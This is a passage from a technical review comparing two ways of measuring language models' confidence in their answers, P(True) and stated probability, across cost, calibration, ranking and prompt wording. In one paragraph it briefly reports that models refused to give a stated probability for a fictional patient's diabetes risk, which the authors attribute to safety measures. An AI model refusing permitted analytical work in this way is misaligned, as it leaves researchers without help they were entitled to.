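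They estimated accuracy as the share of sampled answers that were right, which is too high on hard questions. Suppose the minimum is 3 answers and the maximum is 20. The share of right answers among the first three equals the true accuracy on average, but if none of them is right, sampling continues and can only raise the share from zero. For a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, the rule takes about nine answers on average and gives an average estimate of about 18%. If the model gets the question right 90% of the time, the rule nearly always stops after three answers and the bias is negligible. Early stopping therefore suits accurate models, as Yang and colleagues argued, but it overstates the accuracy of paid models on the questions that are hardest for them.

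Stopping early is safer when a user needs only a majority verdict. A user who plans to collect five verdicts can stop once three agree, because any remaining verdicts can't change the majority. For an answer with a P(True) of 0.95, this takes about 3.2 verdicts on average instead of five.

### Studies that limited measurements because of cost

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) treated open and proprietary models differently because of cost. They tested whether models keep the answers they are most confident in. After a model answered a question, they challenged the answer, for example by telling the model it was incorrect, and recorded whether the answer changed.

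For three open models, they measured confidence in the original answer both by sampling and from token probabilities. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they used only token probabilities, and said that "resource constraints" had ruled out sampling. They could still compare all seven models using token probabilities.

But they couldn't check whether the other measure would have changed the results for proprietary models, and the choice of measure mattered a great deal for the open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.585 with sampling and 0.039 with token probabilities, on a scale from −1 to +1 where +1 means that a model always defends its more confident answers more often.

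In another experiment in the same study, the models had to predict from a few measurements whether a fictional patient had diabetes. Prompting for a stated probability takes little compute, but the models often refused to give one, which Pal and colleagues attribute to built-in safety measures. The experimenters read token probabilities instead.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) compares the numbers that people and models attach to phrases such as "probably". The experimenters took only one sample from models that returned no token probabilities. They say they couldn't afford the thousands of requests needed to estimate a full distribution.

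Cost can also lead researchers to leave out a model or change its settings. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) left out a Gemini reasoning model because running 21,500 questions in three settings, at about $0.39 per question each time, would have cost $25,155. Potash ran Grok 4.7 at low reasoning effort because medium effort, which most of the other models used, would have cost about $94.

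Of these studies, AlDahoul and Zaki's comes closest to using P(True) on open models and P(Correct) on proprietary ones. They tested whether a model is more likely to call a claim false when the person who posted it has a lower-status job. For open models and GPT-4o, they read the normalized probability of "False". They asked the other six commercial models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the claim was to be false. The claims came from a fact-checking website, so the models were judging other people's statements rather than their own answers. The two measures were again chosen because of access, not cost. Their budget evidently allowed many calls, since they sent 36,000 requests to each of the seven commercial models.

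Missing token probabilities can also lead to more sampling. Tian and colleagues collected repeated verdicts from ChatGPT because its token probabilities were unavailable.

### When cost justifies using P(Correct)

If an interface returns log-probabilities and the model gives its verdict without reasoning, cost is a weak argument against P(True). In the example, P(True) with one answer and one token probability costs $0.50 more per 1,000 questions than P(Correct). That adds $500 a day for a service that handles a million questions a day, which might matter to a business, but a researcher with a few thousand questions would hardly notice the difference. P(Correct) may still be the better choice for other reasons, but when one verification call is enough, a study that prices P(True) at 110 calls overstates how much P(Correct) saves.

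Without log-probabilities, a more precise P(True) score costs more because it takes more sampled verdicts. Ten verdicts per answer, without reasoning, cost $9.20 per 1,000 questions, which is seven times as much as P(Correct) but still affordable for most experiments. *AB-RAG* (2026), which tests a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, took three samples per answer from a paid Claude Haiku model because it had no access to token probabilities. A run of 200 questions took about 600 calls, and the whole study cost a few dollars.

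Cost is a much stronger argument against P(True) for models that reason before every reply and return no log-probabilities. ConfidenceBench has 200 questions and covers 15 models. If every model had the example's prices and used 500 reasoning tokens per call, asking for P(Correct) once per question would cost about $34. Estimating P(True) from ten answers per question and ten verdicts on each answer would cost about $3,600, or several times that with models that reason as much as Grok 4.7. A researcher with a small budget could reasonably decide against P(True).

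Even then, a researcher can choose something between one rating and 110 calls, such as asking for P(Correct) on every question and using the full sampling procedure on a random tenth of them. In the example, the sampling adds $119 per 1,000 questions with reasoning, and it lets the researcher measure how closely the two scores agree for that model.

### Using another model or a trained predictor

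The user can instead send the question and the proprietary model's answer to an open model and read P(True) from the open model's token probabilities. The proprietary model's provider charges only for the answer. But the score depends on the open model's knowledge, so a correct answer that only the stronger model could have produced may get a low score. In experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, larger models were better judges and smaller models' answers were easier to judge, which suggests that a small model judging a large model's answers is at a disadvantage on both counts.

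A user without suitable hardware can use a cheap proprietary model for the same job. Dai and colleagues list Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If it gives its verdicts without reasoning, the 100 verdicts per question in the example cost about $2 per 1,000 questions instead of $82. The ten answers from the more expensive model still cost $10, so they account for most of the total.

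Some companies also sell decision models, which return a probability instead of a written reply, and charge only for input. GPT-6 Luna Decisions is listed at $0.10 per million input tokens, so checking 1,000 answers with 200-token prompts would cost two cents.

Dai and colleagues compared eight decision models with eight ordinary language models on simulated cases where they knew the exact probability, such as whether a company would default on its debts. Across three kinds of case, there were fourteen results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy, and ten came from decision models. But GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities for one kind of case, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did for the other two. None of the tasks involved judging another model's answer, so decision models would need testing on that before anyone relied on them for it.

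A trained correctness predictor learns from records of which questions a model got right. *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* studies how to predict whether a frontier model will give a factually correct answer. One training prompt in *Generalized Correctness Models* contains a model's name and a question, followed by "yes" if that model's response was correct and "no" if it wasn't. When the predictor scores a new question, the prompt stops before the "yes" or "no". Including the name lets one predictor learn from several models' records.

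Training such a predictor requires answers known to be right or wrong. Sampling 30 answers to each training question, as in the recipe for P(IK), would cost $30 per 1,000 questions in the example, or $330 with reasoning, plus the cost of marking the answers. After that, each score takes one pass through the predictor. The predictor may not work on new kinds of questions. For example, P(IK) trained on trivia gave uniformly low scores on Lambada. The training answers also come from a particular version of a model, so the user may have to collect new ones when the provider updates it.

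## How well the two measures tell right answers from wrong ones

Tian and colleagues ran an early comparison of the two measures in June 2023 on GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. For P(True), the model gave one answer and then judged ten times whether it was true. For P(Correct), they tested the usual prompt and two variants. One asked for the probability in a separate prompt after the answer. The other asked for four guesses at once, and they kept the most probable.

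The AUC in the table is their measure of accuracy as one discards the least confident answers, not AUROC. Higher is better.

| Score | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUC | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUC | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), ten verdicts | 0.164 | 0.826 | 0.312 | 0.677 | 0.470 | 0.384 |
| P(Correct) | 0.068 | 0.879 | 0.234 | 0.744 | 0.389 | 0.545 |
| Probability stated afterwards | 0.131 | 0.855 | 0.340 | 0.677 | 0.431 | 0.483 |
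| P(Correct), four guesses | 0.054 | 0.896 | 0.065 | 0.763 | 0.203 | 0.455 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.140 | 0.869 | 0.256 | 0.752 | 0.451 | 0.418 |

P(Correct) beat P(True) on all three question sets, in both calibration and AUC. But much of its advantage depended on the model writing the number together with the answer. When the model gave the number afterwards, P(Correct) had a worse ECE on SciQ than P(True) and the same AUC. AUC also rises with accuracy, and different prompts can produce different answers, so small differences in AUC are weak evidence about the scores themselves.

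Sampling probably worsened P(True)'s results too. Tian and colleagues also adjusted each set of scores by temperature scaling, which raises the odds of every score to the same power, chosen on labelled answers. This cut the ECE of P(Correct) on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084, but that of P(True) only from 0.312 to 0.309. After scaling, the Brier score of P(True) was also 0.309. Both results would follow if nearly every score was exactly 0 or 1, because scaling can't change such scores, and their ECE and Brier score both equal the share of answers for which score and outcome disagree. The ten verdicts on each answer were therefore probably almost always unanimous, so P(True) only sorted the answers into two groups. Token probabilities might have ranked the answers within each group.

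The study measured P(True) only for GPT-3.5. Its best-known finding, that stated probabilities often halve the calibration error, comes mainly from comparing them with agreement between sampled answers. Even in those comparisons, better calibration didn't always mean better ranking. On trivia, Claude 1's stated probabilities had a lower ECE than agreement (0.049 against 0.074) but also a lower AUC (0.839 against 0.915).

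### Two newer models on trivia

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compares the two measures on 99 TriviaQA questions.

| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | P(Correct) | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| | P(True) | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(Correct) | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| | P(True) | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |

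The AUROCs are all high, but DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude only eight, too few to show which measure ranks answers better. Moving one of DeepSeek's errors from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by a ninth, or 0.11, three times the difference between the two measures. The same change for Claude would lower its AUROC by 0.125, and its two measures differ by only 0.022.

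The study's P(True) was also a number that the model reported in a second call, without verdicts or token probabilities. The study therefore compares a number written with the answer to one written afterwards, as Tian and colleagues had done. Both studies found better calibration when the model wrote the number with the answer, for all three sets of questions in 2023 and for both models in 2026. This is some evidence against Miao and Ungar's conclusion that answering and rating in the same reply makes the rating worse, although they studied a small model trained only to predict text.

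DeepSeek's second number was too low, averaging 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right. That gap accounts for its whole ECE of 0.133. A user with some labelled answers could correct most of the gap by raising the scores.

The experimenters also checked every apparent error by hand. Automatic matching had marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers to the original 100 questions as wrong, but four of them were right. One of the four said Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, which is correct, while the benchmark's answer was ten. The experimenters dropped a fifth, which concerned the disputed origin of French fries. If a right answer with a high score is labeled wrong, the model looks overconfident, so a few bad labels can distort any comparison with this few errors.

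### Questions about tables

P(True) did much worse in a larger experiment. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) asked models 2,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia. For P(True), the model judged in a separate turn whether its answer was correct. The AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.568 with P(True) and 0.523 with P(Correct). For GPT-4o mini it was 0.608 with P(True) and 0.664 with P(Correct), and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 0.507 with P(True) and 0.812 with P(Correct).

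Gemini's P(Correct) probably did well because its values were spread over more of the scale. GPT-4o's stated numbers were bunched near the top, averaging 99.5% although it got only 76.2% of the questions right, and their AUROC was only 0.522.

The 0.507 for Gemini's P(True) is harder to explain. Voss suggests that the second judgement may interfere with the model's original confidence. The scores themselves also look suspicious. They averaged 0.511, and 74.5% of the answers were right, so the ECE had to be at least 0.234, and the reported ECE is 0.240. If scores are unrelated to correctness, an ECE this close to the minimum means that hardly any of them were above 0.745, although models usually rate their own answers much higher. Most of the scores may have been near 0.5, which would happen if the software often found no usable verdict and recorded a neutral value. In that case the result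 would reflect a failed measurement and reveal little about Gemini's ability to judge its answers.

The answers behind the two scores also differed in accuracy, with only 65.5% of those with a P(Correct) being right. Voss's results on TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions, avoid this problem because accuracy was the same for both measures.

| Model | AUROC: P(Correct) | AUROC: P(True) | ECE: P(Correct) | ECE: P(True) |
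|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.586 | 0.502 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.316 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.506 |
| GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.768 | 0.594 | 0.591 |

P(Correct) was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones for every model except GPT-4o, but P(True) had the lower ECE for all five. Gemini's wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones, yet its P(True) scores had by far the lowest ECE in the table. Only 37.1% of Gemini's answers were right, so any score with a low average would have looked fairly well calibrated.

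Poor calibration is easier to fix than a poor ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Voss fitted a simple curve to labelled answers from the Wikipedia questions and used it to adjust Llama's stated percentages. This cut the ECE from 0.315 to 0.029 but left the AUROC at 0.518. Adding information about the question and the table, such as the number of rows, raised the AUROC to 0.619. The AUROC columns therefore matter more than the ECE for choosing which answers to check.

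Agreement between five sampled answers beat both measures on TableBench, with AUROCs of 0.814 to 0.854 for the three models that Voss tested this way. On the 99 trivia questions, agreement with three further samples scored far below either self-rating, with AUROCs of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude.

The kind of error may explain much of this. By Voss's rough classification, nearly half of Llama's errors on the Wikipedia tables involved aggregation, such as a wrong count or sum. A model that miscounts may well get a different total the next time, so its samples disagree, while a model that has learned a false fact is more likely to repeat it.

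### Long scientific answers

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores on answers that contain a whole chain of reasoning. The questions ranged from simple arithmetic to GPQA, where answers averaged about 2,400 tokens. The researchers applied every method to the same stored responses, so differences in the answers can't explain differences between the scores.

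Many of the open models gave nearly every answer a P(True) close to 1, and these scores were not meaningfully related to accuracy. The probabilities that models stated after answering were mostly a few high numbers and tracked accuracy little better. OpenAI's gpt-oss family was the exception, with stated probabilities that followed accuracy more closely on the hardest questions. Agreement between ten responses was well calibrated across models and subjects.

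One reason may be that a long answer includes arguments for its own conclusion. A model that reads 1,000 tokens of working and must give a verdict in the next token can't redo the calculation, whereas it does redo it for each new sample. Müller and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that agreement compares independent attempts while the other methods use a single one, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

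These results mainly concern calibration. Scores that pile up near 1 can still rank answers, as Llama 3.1 70B's scores did in the earlier experiment with lists of candidates. Müller and colleagues argue that the collapsed token scores have also lost their ranking information, but they chose not to judge the methods by AUROC.

Another option is to break a long text into separate claims. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia articles supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. Confidence averaged 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, but five errors are again too few for a firm estimate.

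### What separates the conflicting results

P(True) had the highest average AUROC of the five methods that Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, using nine models and short factual questions. They read P(True) from token probabilities and asked for the stated confidence in a separate prompt after the answer. Asked who won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, a large Mistral model wrongly answered "Nicole Scherzinger". Averaged over several wordings of the prompts, its stated confidence was 0.96 and its P(True) was 0.07.

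The table sets the studies that report a ranking side by side.

| Questions and models | Source of P(True) | When the model stated its confidence | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, science and misconceptions; GPT-3.5 | Ten verdicts | With the answer | Stated confidence (by AUC) |
| 99 trivia questions; DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | A number reported in a second call | With the answer | One model each way |
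| TableBench; five models | A judgement in a separate turn | With the answer | Stated confidence for four of five |
| Four sets of short questions; nine models | Token probabilities | After the answer | P(True), on average |

P(True) seems to do best when researchers read it from token probabilities and compare it with a number stated afterwards. Estimating it from repeated verdicts instead produces ties, and in 2023 a number stated afterwards was less useful than one written with the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used the same two conditions and also favours P(True), though on calibration rather than on telling right answers from wrong ones. P(True) had a lower ECE than a stated percentage for each of six open models in the chat format, for example 0.113 against 0.414 for Llama 3.1 70B.

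In that experiment, the models judged all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. This gave the measure with lower numbers a large advantage. Giving every option 25% would have produced a Brier score of 0.1875, and only Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) did better, at 0.183.

The method of measurement is unlikely to explain the whole split. For Llama 3.1 70B, replacing token probabilities with repeated verdicts lowered AUROC by about 0.05, while Gemini's two scores on the Wikipedia tables differed by 0.305. The studies also differ in models, subjects and answer length, and none varied these factors one at a time.

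A measure can have a good AUROC and still be no help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose difficulty varied evenly from trivial to impossible, with ten answers to each. They gave every answer, right or wrong, a score equal to the chance of getting its question right. The scores had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, even though all ten answers to a question got the same one.

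Across all nine models, P(True) distinguished different answers to the same question better than a random baseline did, and stated confidence did not. On one biology question, for example, GPT-4o stated a confidence of 0.90 for the right answer, the ovary, and 0.95 for a wrong answer, the Fallopian tubes. Its P(True) was 1.00 for the right answer and 0.00 for the wrong one. The case for using P(True) is therefore stronger when picking the best of several candidate answers than when looking for questions a model is likely to get wrong.

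### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Both measures tend to rise when the conversation presents an answer as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this by placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asking the model how likely the answer is to be correct. In the multiple-choice test, the experimenters supplied the answers, so the model had not written even the ones shown in its own turn.

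The table shows the average increase when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The first four rows are averages over six open models. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Questions | Rise in P(True) | Rise in stated percentage | Rise in ECE: P(True) | Rise in ECE: stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.098 | 0.179 |
| MMLU, no options | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.148 |
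| GSM8k | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.077 | 0.087 |

P(True) was less affected than P(Correct) on MMLU, but more affected on GSM8k and slightly more on TruthfulQA, so neither measure is clearly safer. The size of the effect varied widely between models. On four-option MMLU, the stated percentage rose by 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.354 for Qwen3 30B. Confidence expressed in words, from "very low" to "very high", had the largest average rise, 0.268.

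A uniform rise in confidence would leave AUROC unchanged. But confidence in some wrong answers rose from near zero in the user's message to as much as 60% in the assistant's turn, so the effect may well damage ranking too. The study measured ECE and the Brier score, so the size of any damage to ranking is unknown.

Sampling a hundred verdicts on an answer in the assistant's turn only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score. Moving the answer into the user's message helps, and takes no extra calls if the user already sends a verification prompt. With P(Correct), moving the answer requires a second call.

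### Wording and language

Rewording a prompt can change a score by more than the two measures differ from each other. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* measures P(Correct) again for the same 99 trivia answers, once with a reworded prompt and once with a prompt for the probability that the answer is wrong. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

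The two new P(True) prompts lowered Claude's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Both are below its P(Correct) AUROC of 0.937, so a small change of wording reversed which measure did better. DeepSeek's AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the different wording.

Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence varied more with wording than P(True) did. For one answer from GPT-4o, seven prompts produced stated values from 0.05 to 0.95, while P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00. To test stated confidence, they reworded the request for the rating, including its scale and whether the model replied with a number or a phrase. For P(True), however, they reworded the instruction that had asked for the answer and left the verification prompt unchanged, so their result doesn't show how much P(True) would vary with the wording of the verification prompt.

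Translating the verification prompt has a similar effect. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer and the language of the verification prompt. The words "True" and "False" stayed in English, so the software always read the same tokens.

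Changing only the language of the verification prompt moved the ECE by up to 0.04. Accuracy couldn't change, because the models judged the same stored answers. Matching the language of the answer to that of the question or the verification prompt improved AUROC on trivia and on questions tied to particular cultures, but didn't improve calibration. Yeom and colleagues measured only P(True), so their experiment doesn't show whether stated numbers would be more reliable across languages.

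They also found that the choice of marker can distort comparisons between languages. On multiple-choice questions, checking the chosen option gave an accuracy gap of 0.198 between English and Hindi. When a language model marked the same answers, the measured gap fell to 0.038 because the model marked many wrong answers as correct. Confidence scores that were well calibrated against one set of marks would look badly calibrated against the other.

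Repeating the same prompt can't remove these effects. The language still mattered when Yeom and colleagues read token probabilities, which have no sampling noise. Averaging over several wordings should help more, because the shifts don't all go in the same direction. Spreading ten calls over five wordings would probably be a better use of money than making all ten with one wording.

### Mistakes that every sample repeats

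DeepSeek got nine of the 99 trivia questions wrong, and Claude got eight wrong. For four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer, so these answers receive the highest possible agreement score.

More samples would expose some of these errors. A model that gives a wrong answer half the time will repeat it in all three extra samples 12.5% of the time, but with ten extra samples it will repeat it in all ten only 0.1% of the time. But if it gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, the agreement score settles near 0.95 no matter how many samples the user draws. Müller and colleagues list shared errors of this kind among the conditions under which agreement fails, though they found no sign that such errors were systematic on their scientific questions.

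Repeated verdicts have the same weakness. GPT-3.5's P(True) had an ECE of 0.470 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, compared with 0.164 on ordinary trivia.

P(Correct) also did badly on TruthfulQA, but less badly than P(True). When Tian and colleagues let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 express their confidence in phrases, both models used markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other questions. A model may detect that a question resembles a trick question even when its answer repeats the misconception, and a stated number can reflect that.

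Asking for alternative answers in the same prompt lowered the models' stated confidence further. When GPT-4 gave four guesses instead of one, its ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.350 to 0.198. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.622 to 0.619, so the lower confidence scores were no more useful for identifying misconceptions.

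## Comparing models that were measured in different ways

Some studies measure P(True) for open models but ask proprietary ones for P(Correct), usually because the proprietary interfaces don't return token probabilities. Any difference they find between the two groups of models may come from the difference between the two measures.

Suppose a study tests an open model and a proprietary model on the same questions, and each gets 70% right. The open model has a mean P(True) of 0.68, and the proprietary model has a mean P(Correct) of 0.92. The open model's confidence almost matches its accuracy, while the proprietary model looks overconfident by 0.22. But the study measured each model in only one way, so it has only two of the four numbers it needs. The table shows two ways to fill in the others.

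| | Open model: P(True) | Open model: P(Correct) | Proprietary model: P(True) | Proprietary model: P(Correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the measure matters | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Only the model matters | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The two models are equally confident in the first row, while the proprietary model is far more confident in the second. The study's two numbers fit both rows, a problem statisticians call confounding. Asking more questions would make those numbers more precise but wouldn't show which row is right.

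The choice of measure alone can produce a gap this large. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives Llama 3.1 70B an ECE of 0.113 using P(True) and 0.414 when the same model states its confidence as a percentage.

The gap between measures varies in direction and size, so subtracting a standard correction from every stated probability wouldn't work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that the probabilities of answer tokens tended to be higher than stated confidence, the opposite of the invented case. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses and tests how well one stated probability can stand in for that belief. For the best models, the stated probability retained over 90% of the belief's power to predict the model's other responses, but it was a much poorer summary for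 weak models. A correction estimated on small open models may therefore be wrong for a large proprietary one.

### Scores for a question and scores for an answer

Using the full sampling procedure adds another mismatch, because question-level P(True) concerns a typical sampled answer, while P(Correct) concerns one particular answer. In the Canberra example, a stated 92% for "Canberra" would equal that answer's P(True) but exceed the question-level score of 0.65 by 0.27.

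The mismatch affects AUROC too. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and correctly classifies every answer as right or wrong. Its question-level P(True) is 0.9 or 0.5, and its P(Correct) is 1 or 0. If the experimenters grade one sampled answer per question, both scores are perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC is 1 for P(Correct) and 0.74 for question-level P(True).

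Even "confidence in a question" has more than one meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* defines it as the model's highest confidence in any answer, which would be 0.92 in the Canberra example instead of 0.65. The simplest way to avoid these mismatches is to compute P(True) for the answer that P(Correct) rates, and to grade that same answer.

### Which results carry over

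Accuracy doesn't depend on the confidence scores, so comparisons of accuracy are still valid if asking for a number doesn't change the answers. Comparisons between models measured the same way are also valid, as are comparisons of one model's confidence across subjects.

AUROC is still partly comparable between models measured in different ways. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence scores leaves it unchanged, so if a proprietary model's stated numbers were all too high but in the right order, that would not lower its AUROC. But stated numbers can also be tied, which can change AUROC. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models often rounded their stated numbers to multiples of 5%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on such values.

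Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, and two wrong ones have 0.95 and 0.93. The AUROC is 0.83. Rounding to the nearest 5% makes all five scores 0.95, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. Researchers can check for this effect without calling the models again by rounding the open models' P(True) in the same way and recomputing AUROC. If the open models' advantage disappears, it probably came from the finer scale.

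Changing the measure can also change the order of the answers, which rescaling can't do. When two models are scored with different measures, a higher AUROC therefore shows that one combination of model and measure ranks the model's answers better than the other combination does. It doesn't show that the model itself is better at recognizing its own errors.

ECE, the Brier score and fixed thresholds depend on the size of the scores, so they aren't comparable between models whose scores were obtained in different ways. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which has models play 20 Questions, reads token probabilities from models that don't reason and asks reasoning models to state a probability. It discards a candidate if the model gives any of the recorded answers a probability of 0.2 or less. If one kind of score tends to be lower than the other, the same cutoff removes more candidates for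 the models measured that way.

### The same answers after different prompts

Token probabilities depend on the prompt, so using them for every model doesn't alone make the scores comparable. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model wrote an answer and a stated probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the mark fixed, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities after each of three prompts. This mean measures how likely the answer's wording is and is not P(True).

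| Score | Text before the answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Request for an answer and its probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score | Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score | Question in the user's message, "Answer:" in the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score | Request for an answer and its probability | 0.308 | 0.757 |

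The stated probability ranked the answers better than the token score measured after the two plain prompts, but worse than the token score measured after the original prompt, which had produced the answers. The average ECE of the token score barely changed, even though the mean token score rose from 0.149 after the first plain prompt to 0.732 after the original prompt. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the first plain prompt, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original one.

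Switching between these two prompts changed the difference in ECE between stated and token scores by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average difference itself (0.304). Counting only clear reversals, the switch changed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations by ECE and in 8 by AUROC.

Most of the change came from telling the model to reply with only a short guess. Without that instruction, a model may start a full sentence instead, which would make the bare answer "Canberra" improbable whether or not it is right. Also asking for a probability made little difference to the ranking.

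The effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. But when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, the AUROC difference changed by only 0.043 on average, and the ranking of the measures by AUROC stayed the same. P(True) also uses fixed labels, so it may be less sensitive than the likelihood of a free-text answer, but Kim and Kang didn't test that. They also didn't test proprietary models or reasoning before the answer.

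The rule for marking answers also affected the comparison. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match changed the ECE difference by 0.181 after the first plain prompt but by 0.005 after the original prompt. After the plain prompt, token scores were mostly below accuracy and stated scores were above it. Stricter marking lowered accuracy, which brought it closer to the token scores and further from the stated ones. Using the same marking rule for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison.

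### A benchmark with two kinds of probability

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on decisions such as whether a message is phishing. Seven proprietary language models wrote a probability for every option. For thirteen open models, the researchers read the token probabilities of the option labels. The other ten were decision models, which return probabilities directly. None of these scores is P(True), but the benchmark also mixes probabilities that models state with ones that researchers read.

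The table gives some of the results. Its Brier scores sum the squared differences over all options, so they range from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the Brier scores in earlier sections.

| Model | Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Stated | 81.1% | 0.232 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Label tokens | 73.9% | 0.474 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stated | 71.2% | 0.461 |
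| Qwen3.8-27B | Label tokens | 70.2% | 0.391 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Returned directly | 68.6% | 0.424 |

Chen and colleagues say they asked the proprietary models to state probabilities so they could get one for every option through a text interface. They label the source of each group's probabilities and rank the models by accuracy rather than Brier score. But they also compare Brier scores across the groups, and they don't list the difference in method as a limitation.

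The researchers warn that token probabilities can be overconfident. Gemma gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions. If it had given 100% to every option it chose, its Brier score would have been about 0.52, not much worse than its actual score of 0.474. Gemma might have given more cautious numbers if the researchers had asked it to state its confidence, so its poor score may be due more to the measure than to the model.

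The OpenAI Decisions API uses the same underlying model as GPT-6 Luna, so comparing their results gives some idea of how much the method matters. The API's Brier score was 0.037 better than Luna's, even though its accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower. However, the interface also changed the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Accuracy on subjective judgements fell from 69.0% with Luna to 38.3% with the API, which accounts for more than half of the overall drop.

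Still, 0.037 is almost three times the difference between Gemma and GPT-6 Luna, so their difference is weak evidence about which of the two gives better probabilities. Claude's lead of 0.159 over Qwen is harder to attribute to the method, although the method's effect on one OpenAI model may not be typical.

The models also differed in their use of reasoning, which can't be turned off in Claude Opus 5.5 and was off for Qwen. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose to 75.6% and its mean confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430.

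### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to ask the open models for P(Correct) as well, which takes one more call per question. In the invented case, if the open model's mean P(Correct) were 0.90, the two models would be stating almost the same confidence. *ConfidenceBench* uses only stated confidence and leaves the comparison with log-probabilities to future work. Asking for P(Correct) may reveal little about how well many small open models can rank their answers, because they write nearly the same high number for every answer.

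If a proprietary model's interface returns token probabilities, a study can use both measures on every model. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports both token-based and stated confidence for open and proprietary models that accept images. GPT-4o's token-based confidence had an ECE of 0.549 on one set of questions, and the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, had an ECE of 0.477 on another. If the study had used only one measure per model, either model could have looked like the unreliable one, depending on which measure was used for each.

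If a proprietary model's interface returns only text, researchers can estimate P(True) on a random subset of the questions the model answered and compare it with P(Correct) for the same answers. Suppose the subset has 200 questions and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.25/√200, or about 0.018, so the 95% confidence interval is the mean difference plus or minus about 0.035.

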